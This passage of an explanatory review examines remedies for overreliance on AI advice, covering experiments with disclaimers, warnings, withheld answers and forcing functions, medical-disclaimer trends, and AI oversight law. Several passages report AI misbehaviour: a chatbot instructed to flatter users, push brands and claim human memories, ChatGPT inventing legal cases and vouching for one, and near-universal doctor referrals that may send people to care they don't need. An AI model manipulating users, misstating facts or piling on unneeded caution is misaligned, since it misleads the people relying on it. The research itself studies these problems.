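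The experiment also didn't measure whether people accept wrong advice. The passages didn't answer questions the participants had asked, and nobody checked whether the chatbot had introduced errors into the essays. The smaller share of copied text is encouraging because people who copy less have fewer chances to copy a mistake, but it doesn't show that participants were good at choosing what to copy.

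Su and colleagues disabled copying between the essay and other windows, but outside a laboratory, users could get around the lock by asking a different chatbot for the first two sentences. Delaying help can also be a disadvantage when time is short. Su and colleagues cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking under time pressure but could impair it when people had enough time. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such strategies in single sessions and don't yet know whether they preserve people's expertise.

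### An AI that sometimes stays silent

The most drastic restriction is for the AI to give no answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changes how people treat the answers they do get. The researchers recruited 600 people and analyzed data from 455, excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks or whom the software flagged as bots.

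Participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. In fact, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random from the middle four.

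In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it:

| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was significant, but the drop among the less confident was not significant on its own. If the two versions of the AI had served the same mix of people, the average acceptance rate would have been about 64% for both, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that silence had no effect.

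Among confident people whose first answer was wrong, sometimes withholding the AI's advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it. People whose AI was sometimes silent accepted its advice 61% of the time before the first silence and 67% afterward. Among people who always received advice, acceptance fell from 57% to 41%. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

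Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that they are spared this effort when the AI stays silent. Confident people did report less mental burden with the silent AI. But in the researchers' analysis, the lower burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

Another possible explanation is that constant advice annoyed people. In cases where one AI gave no advice, the other recommended one of the two good options, even to people who had already picked the other good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, which is evidence against this. But their analysis covered only the small group of confident people, so it doesn't rule this explanation out.

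The study shows that the AI's silence can make confident people more willing to accept its advice, which reduces underreliance when the advice is good. The results don't measure overreliance, because the AI's advice was always sound. If some of it had been wrong, the same willingness could have led these people to follow more bad advice.

### Withholding doubtful answers

In real use, a system would withhold the answers it was most likely to get wrong, rather than a random selection. Users can't follow a wrong answer they never see. This is an advantage over warnings, which people often ignore. But users also lose any right answers the system withholds.

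Take the chatbot from the earlier example, which gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Suppose it withholds answers instead of marking them. The accurate filter below catches 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as the flag did. The weak filter catches about 25% and 11%, the rates at which the models tested by Sadi and colleagues hedged:

| | Accurate filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
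| Wrong answers withheld | 70 | 25 |
| Right answers withheld | 90 | 100 |
| Error rate among the answers shown | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| AI's accuracy on the withheld questions | 56% | 80% |

Users who would otherwise accept every AI answer benefit from withholding only if they get more of the withheld questions right than the AI would have. The last row shows the accuracy they must exceed on those questions, which is 56% with the accurate filter and 80% with the weak one. Whether withholding helps therefore depends heavily on how well the model can identify its likely errors, which varies a great deal between models and tasks.

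Whether holding back output helps also depends on the user. A specialist might easily get 56% of the doubtful questions right, while a beginner might not. Some researchers have therefore built systems that take the person's ability into account. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw an explanation, but saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. The participants thought more independently and overrelied less.

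A warning is better for users who check doubtful answers, because they can correct the wrong ones and keep the right ones. Withholding doubtful answers makes more sense when users tend to ignore warnings and a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

A system that withholds answers should also tell users when it is withholding one. The students in Skitka's experiment often missed events when the cockpit aid gave no alert. A message such as "No advice available" avoids that problem, but in a long answer, such as the summary of Aarons's trial, the system would have to mark each place where it left something out.

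## Which works better when the two are tested side by side?

Few experiments have tested disclaimers or warnings directly against designs that make users think, and neither approach has proved clearly better. In one experiment, a one-sentence disclaimer did at least as well as two more demanding designs on reasoning questions, but no remedy made people's final answers significantly more accurate. In another, a warning made people less likely to go along with a manipulative chatbot, and requiring them to reply to the warning in writing had no detectable extra benefit.

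### Why results from separate experiments can't be ranked

The size of a remedy's effect depends partly on the task, so comparing results from different experiments doesn't show which remedy works better. Forcing designs cut the rate at which people followed wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, while links to sources cut it by 10 points in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. But the two tasks differed in the number of options and in how often the AI was wrong. On the hard yes-or-no questions in the sources experiment, some people would also have given the same wrong answers without the AI, and no remedy for overreliance could have changed that.

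Users also differ in how easily AI misleads them. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones, so a remedy tested on the inexperienced group would have had more errors to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

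Even results for the same remedy can conflict. Sources helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found the opposite pattern among 46 physicians. They answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer:

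| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 34% | 77% |
| Wrong advice followed | 8% | 65% |

When a source seemed to support the answer, physicians followed far more advice, both correct and incorrect, and were worse at telling the two apart. But the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to think its source supported it.

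A direct comparison avoids most of these problems, because every group answers the same questions and receives equally accurate advice. The result may still not apply to other tasks.

### A disclaimer against two more demanding designs

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues compared three remedies with 400 people recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated the contents of two jars, one with 403 chickpeas and the other with 856 jellybeans. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice came in one of four forms:

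- The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation.
- The disclaimer group saw the same advice, followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem.
- The highlighting group saw the same advice with the less probable words in red or pink.
- The implicit-answer group saw an argument for an answer that the advice never named. For the jars, the advice left out the last step of the calculation.

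The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when their first answer differed from the AI's. The p-values compare each remedy with the control group:

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% (p = 0.2) | 52% (p = 0.1) | 58% (p = 0.2) |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% (p = 0.05) | 38% (p = 0.01) | 37% (p = 0.002) |
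| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 (p = 0.04) | 1.35 (p = 0.2) | 1.54 (p = 0.09) |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people also seem to have followed correct advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, which compares the two rates.

This is weak evidence that the disclaimer was the best of the three. Bo and colleagues tested each remedy against the control group, not against the other remedies, and the ratios for the disclaimer and the implicit answer are close. They also made 36 comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for the number of tests, as they had planned. If no remedy had any effect, about two of the 36 would be significant by chance. Eight were significant, so some of the effects are probably real, but the disclaimer's effect on the ratio has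 the highest p-value of the eight. It would not remain significant after a standard correction for even the three ratios in the table.

No remedy significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Rejecting more wrong advice did so little for accuracy partly because the questions had five options and people's first answers were usually wrong. Someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer and kept their own wrong answer avoided overreliance but still got the question wrong.

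On the jars, the results depend on how far a person must move toward the advice before it counts as following it. Advice was helpful if it was closer to the true number than the person's first estimate. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group:

| Movement toward the advice | Advice | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Helpful | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
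| Any | Unhelpful | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| More than half the gap | Helpful | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| More than half the gap | Unhelpful | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Nearly the whole gap | Helpful | 47% | 39% | 30%* | 34% |
| Nearly the whole gap | Unhelpful | 32% | 21%* | 23% | 33% |

No remedy significantly improved the ratio at any of the three thresholds. The implicit answer reduced the use of unhelpful advice the most at the first two thresholds, but it also made people use much less of the helpful advice. With it, people moved more than halfway toward the advice 45% of the time, whether the advice was helpful or unhelpful. The paper gives p = 0.17 for the drop from 80% to 45%, which is probably a misprint, since a drop that large should be clearly significant in a sample of this size.

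The missing step may explain why the implicit answer didn't help people tell good estimates from bad ones. To find the AI's estimate, people had to finish a calculation, such as multiplying the number of layers by the number of beans in each. The multiplication doesn't show whether the AI counted the layers correctly, so people could do the extra work, or skip it and ignore the advice, without learning whether the advice was good.

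The more demanding designs also took longer. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. With the implicit answer, this ratio was nearly twice the control group's on the jars. Highlighting also added a significant amount of time, while the disclaimer added little. Each of the three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate and say it gave them less confidence.

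Each participant answered only two questions per task, so the results may depend on those particular questions. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong, which favors general wariness. The median session lasted under ten minutes, too short to show whether people would start to ignore the disclaimer, a risk that Bo and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also asked participants not to use outside resources, so those who read the reminder to verify the advice could only think the question through again. The disclaimer might have more effect where people can look things up, or less effect where they aren't asked to answer first.

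### A warning with and without a required reply

*AI Watchdog*, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, tests more directly whether a forcing function adds anything to a warning. The researchers had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user at ten points, for example by flattering them, favoring a brand or claiming to have human memories. After each attempt, the user could follow the chatbot's suggestion or not.

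Two groups used a separate program that monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, an animated dog on the screen barked and the program displayed a question for the user to think about. People in one of these groups could dismiss the question, while those in the other had to write a reply before they could continue. Two more groups had a lesson on manipulation before the conversation instead, one of them with a writing exercise. Each group had 30 people:

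| Group | Suggestions followed | p-value, against no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Lesson and writing exercise | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning, reply optional | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Warning, reply required | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Only the warning without a required reply had a significant effect. In the clearest example, people chose between two hotels, and the chatbot praised the one with the higher price and lower ratings. Half of the people with no intervention chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning and didn't have to reply.

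The warning with a required reply may have worked as well as the warning alone, but 30 people per group were too few to tell. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.194). The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 1 percentage point in favor of the required reply to 20 points against it. The same calculation comparing the required reply with no intervention gives a range from roughly no effect to an 18-point reduction.

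Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply could backfire by taking attention away from the chatbot's message, or by letting people justify what they already wanted to do. They did not test either explanation. They accepted any text as a reply, so some people may have typed a few words just to continue.

The warnings were fairly accurate. In the group that could dismiss them, the program missed an average of 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations and gave about four warnings during the other 18 chatbot messages. A general disclaimer would have covered all 28 messages equally, but the experiment did not include one, so it can't show how much the timing of the warnings mattered.

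The experiment also measured whether people yielded to manipulation, which is different from accepting an error. A chatbot can flatter someone and then suggest a good museum, and accepting that suggestion is not a mistake. The table covers only suggestions that came with manipulation, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made people reject good suggestions elsewhere in the conversation. The choices also had no real consequences, since nobody had to pay for the hotel.

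In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found that people who had to identify the AI's assumptions changed their rating of its work more often than those who just clicked "Proceed" (p = 0.03). This measure can favor a forcing function because it counts any change, including one from a right judgment to a wrong one. The difference was also no longer significant after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences among people and tasks.

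### Do people end up making better decisions?

The LSAT results suggest that a remedy could reduce overreliance without improving decisions. The broadest evidence on final performance comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

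On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). This loss may have been smaller in later experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

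The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
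|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can recognize a woodpecker can notice when the AI misidentifies one, but people who spot fake reviews barely better than chance have little basis for overruling it. If this is right, remedies for overreliance will help least where the AI is much better than its users, because those users are least able to find its errors.

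The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered few of the remedies. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people performed with AI. However, the analysis mostly compared separate experiments, which also differed in their tasks and users. An average across experiments can also hide opposite effects, such as when explanations expose errors in one task but only persuade people in another.

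Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same results and found a possible example. When people saw explanations but never learned whether their answers were right, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also got feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

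This evidence is tentative because only 24 results came from conditions with both features, and none of the studies varied feedback on its own. It is consistent with Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people who received pay and feedback became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People working with newer AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each of three stages, so some errors may remain, but the pattern matches their earlier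 analysis of mostly different experiments.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People could have gained by trusting a better AI more, without catching more of its errors. Giving people and AI different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. These findings also come from comparing different experiments, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

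### Equal accuracy, opposite behavior

Final accuracy is not enough to judge a remedy either. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two remedies that improve accuracy equally but have opposite effects on reliance. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations on two-option questions and 70 are right. Without a remedy, users follow half of its right recommendations and half of its wrong ones:

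| | No remedy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 35 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 50 | 60 | 60 |

Remedy A eliminates overreliance, while Remedy B makes people follow every wrong recommendation. Both lead to the same number of correct decisions, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would find no difference between them, while one that measured only overreliance would show a huge advantage for A. Which remedy is better depends on whether following wrong recommendations does more harm than rejecting correct ones.

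Real remedies can also change how much advice people follow without making them better at choosing which advice to follow. In an earlier experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues describe, explanations highlighted some of the features behind an AI's recommendations. People overrode the AI more often when the highlighted features related to gender, and less often when the features related only to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

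Schoeffer and colleagues also show that people who override an AI too often can't do better than the AI would alone. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions. A user who overrides it 21 times can correct at most 10 errors, so at least 11 of the overrides must replace right answers with wrong ones, and the user does worse than the AI however well they choose. The limit is lower for a more accurate AI, so a remedy can encourage fewer overrides before users are certain to do worse than the AI. If the AI is right 98% of the time, more than four overrides in 100 are too many.

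### How the remedies compare

The table below lists the experiments on each remedy. The percentages in different rows come from different experiments, so a larger drop in one row doesn't mean its remedy works better. Users' opinions are also an imperfect guide, because people may dislike a remedy for exposing the AI's errors or like one that has little effect. In Todkar's survey, for instance, people still considered AI-generated content generally credible when it came with a disclaimer.

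| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Following right advice | Time cost | Users' liking | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Usually little change; fell from 56% to 44% on LSAT questions | Usually little change | Almost none | Slightly lower ratings of the AI in some trials | Moderate: several trials, most with small or no effects |
| Answer-specific warning | Falls if the warnings mostly mark wrong answers; otherwise may not change | Little change if the warnings are well aimed; can fall if they aren't | Some, mainly for rereading or checking | Highlighting lowered ratings of the advice | Moderate that aim matters; weak for warnings based on a chatbot's own confidence |
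| Explanations | Often rises; falls when errors are easy to see in the explanation | Usually rises | Some reading, but can save time on checking | People gave up more pay for them on harder mazes | Fairly strong: many experiments on varied tasks |
| Sources | Fell from 78% to 68% in a randomized experiment | Rose from 67% to 73% in the same experiment | Little, unless people open them | Several users found answers with sources more credible | Weak: few randomized tests, with mostly accurate sources |
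| Cognitive forcing function | Fell from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment; no clear drop in later tests | Probably falls slightly | Varies; 30 seconds per answer in the waiting design | Rated more complex; less popular with people high in need for cognition | Mixed: one clear success and several null results |
| Restricted output | Falls in some designs, such as from 56% to 37% with implicit answers | Often falls too | Often longer; nearly double on the jars | Implicit answers rated less helpful | Weak: few tests of each design |

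## What do AI products and laws rely on now?

AI companies rely mainly on general disclaimers, and many laws rely on disclosure, although neither has changed people's behavior much in trials. A few newer rules restrict what a chatbot may do, or require that a person be able to check and override the system.

### What chatbot users see

ChatGPT shows the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which Kıyak and colleagues tested on medical students. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini show similar notices. Chatbots also add links when they search the web.

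The warning can be harder to find in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google has said that these will tell people when it's important to seek expert advice. But the Guardian found no such warning when a health summary first appeared (Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). A warning appeared only after users clicked "Show more", and it was in smaller type below the extra text.

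In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced study modes, a form of restricted output. A student who asks for the solution to an equation gets a hint or a question instead. Study modes depend on the student wanting to do the work, because the student can switch them off at any time. The Engage-to-Unlock chatbot, by contrast, wrote nothing for people until they had started their essay.

Chatbots also refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but mostly to prevent misuse. They usually answer medical questions and now rarely add that they aren't doctors.

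### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025. They used 500 health questions based on common web searches and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions). They submitted each one three times and counted the replies in which the model stated that it was not a medical professional or could not replace one:

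| Models released in | Replies to questions with a disclaimer | Replies to images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | Not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | No overall figure given |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies to questions. If all nine models from that year count equally in the average, the other eight averaged about 1%.

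The 2025 figure for images looks like a mistake. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The four models' average rate is about 10%, so disclaimers on images fell by roughly half, not by 95%.

Even when disclaimers were common, they were a poor guide to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its replies about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous. Models did add disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. But *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

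Chatbots still tell people to see a doctor. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues sent four models 227 real patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 replies, 97% recommended seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms persisted.

The two studies seem to conflict because they counted different things. Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to consult a doctor, while Reis and colleagues counted it together with disclaimers. Grok 3, which both studies tested, gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89% of its replies in the second told the patient to see a professional, rather than to do so only if the symptoms got worse.

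A referral is more useful than a disclaimer in that it gives patients a next step. But when nearly every answer includes a referral, patients can't use it to tell whether they need to see a professional. A physician and a psychologist judged that online advice was enough to start with for 77 of the 227 patients, yet the published totals imply that at least 90% of the replies to those patients still recommended a professional. Reis and colleagues warn that such caution could lead people to use health care they don't need.

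Urgent referrals, such as advice to go to an emergency department, matched the urgency of the case better. All four models gave them more often in more urgent cases, but their thresholds differed. GPT-4o gave only 23, two of them to low-urgency patients, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87, so at least 47 went to patients outside the high-urgency group. These counts are rough because GPT-4o rated the replies, and for some models its ratings agreed only moderately with those of two doctors.

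### Is it a loss?

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline a safety concern. They argue that even a highly accurate model can't replace professional advice, and that without a disclaimer people may think a clinician has approved a fluent answer. They want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adapted to how serious the case is.

Alternatively, fewer warnings may make sense as models improve. Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). This doesn't show that companies removed disclaimers because accuracy had improved, since newer models differed in many other ways. But general wariness does more harm when the AI is usually right, and people ignore warnings they see constantly. In an opinion piece on Doximity, a network for physicians, a clinician describes a Tennessee nurse who was convicted of homicide after overriding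 a pop-up warning and giving the wrong drug. The clinician blames a system in which warnings were so common that overriding them had become routine.

Neither study measured what patients did, and the research on that is mixed. Reis and colleagues cite one study suggesting that disclaimers alone hardly affect people, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. In trials, general disclaimers usually made little difference. Dropping "I am not a doctor" therefore probably matters little as long as chatbots still tell people with dangerous symptoms to see a doctor. It would be much more serious if chatbots stopped giving that advice.

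### What the law requires

| Rule | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand it, stay aware of automation bias and override it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
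| California, SB 243 | Tell users of a companion chatbot that it is AI if they could mistake it for a person; remind minors at least every three hours | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, S9051B | Keep 12 categories of unsafe features away from users under 18 | January 1, 2027 |

The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. The law gave businesses more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU's only rule on automation bias therefore won't apply to anyone for another year.

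A company can comply with the chatbot rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act without telling people that the system makes mistakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice will let people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". The trials give little reason to expect this, since a similar notice had no detectable effect on users of the flattering chatbot. The rule also doesn't require a notice when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, so most users of a well-known chatbot may never see one.

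Another part of Article 50 may do more to encourage checking. Organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission's guidance defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and a spell-check doesn't count. A newspaper can therefore avoid the label by checking the text properly, though it could also claim a review that nobody did.

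Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

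Awareness is a modest goal because it doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. Nearly all of Skitka's students knew that the cockpit aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also requires that people be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, which at least lets them act when they doubt it.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the supplier, rather than the organization using the system, responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias. The organization must only assign competent people to oversee the system. The supplier controls the design, but the bias also depends on workload, motivation and training, which the organization controls. A breach would also be hard to prove, because many decisions made with these systems have no established right answer to compare with. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the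 Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as one that recognizes faces, before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, pairs caught no more errors than individuals did, but they shared one task instead of checking separately. Separate checkers could still make the same mistake if both see the system's result first. National or EU law can waive the rule for policing and border control, where a false match may do the most harm.

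California's SB 243 relies mostly on notices, though it also requires companies to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, instead restricts what chatbots can do. It bars them from pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm when talking with minors, and it requires companies to verify users' ages (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The bill that the legislature passed also banned other features, including flattery and claims to be an authority figure, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The state attorney general could sue companies that break the law (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

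The ban on flattery fits the evidence better than a warning would. After banners failed to reduce a flattering chatbot's influence in an experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues recommended changing how the model behaves. The ban may be hard to enforce because a court would have to distinguish flattery from ordinary encouragement. It also doesn't cover adults, who were the participants in that experiment.

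**US medical software.** A 2016 federal law exempts some decision aids for clinicians from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review as medical devices. One condition is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias, the tendency to overrely on automated suggestions, is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options and when people have little time. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate.

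Many participants in the experiments on explanations and sources never reviewed the reasons for a recommendation, even though they could. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a 2026 opinion piece in STAT, argues that research must go beyond making outputs traceable and should test how much information clinicians need, when they need it and in what form, such as a long list of possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones.

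### Can people do the job that oversight rules give them?

In the 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. The policies assume that a human overseer will catch the algorithm's errors, but the research suggests that people seldom do so reliably. Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because they make it easier for a government to justify using a flawed algorithm and shift the blame for its errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

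Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The experiments support much of this, but how well people catch an AI's errors varies a good deal with the task and their skill at it. This is a good reason to test oversight in each setting before relying on it, as Green proposes.

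### Who pays for the error

A disclaimer can protect a company even if no user acts on it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because ChatGPT had warned users that its output could be wrong. The journalist who received the false statement also had not believed it.

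The protection has limits. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Another page on the airline's website correctly said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

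Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated filings that cite AI-invented cases as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. Aarons received a fine of the same size three years later. Physicians also remain liable for their decisions, whatever the source of the advice.

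So a notice may shift the consequences of an error from the company to a professional user without making the error less likely. That could still improve safety if the prospect of a penalty made professionals check more. But the evidence on accountability is mixed, and Aarons filed his brief after several years of widely reported sanctions.

### Disclosure as honesty

Disclaimers may be worth keeping even if they change little. People have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine and whether it makes things up, just as patients have an interest in knowing a drug's side effects even if they would take it anyway. Aarons's explanation to Reuters suggests that some people don't already know these things about AI.

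Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings "may offer a false sense of protection". That is a good argument against accepting a warning as a substitute for a safer product, but a company can provide both.

If the purpose of a disclaimer is honesty, though, the usual wording is too vague to serve it well. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be true of a system that was wrong once in 1,000 answers and of one that was wrong half the time. Companies measure how often their models err on different kinds of questions, and a notice could include those figures, which most users don't know.
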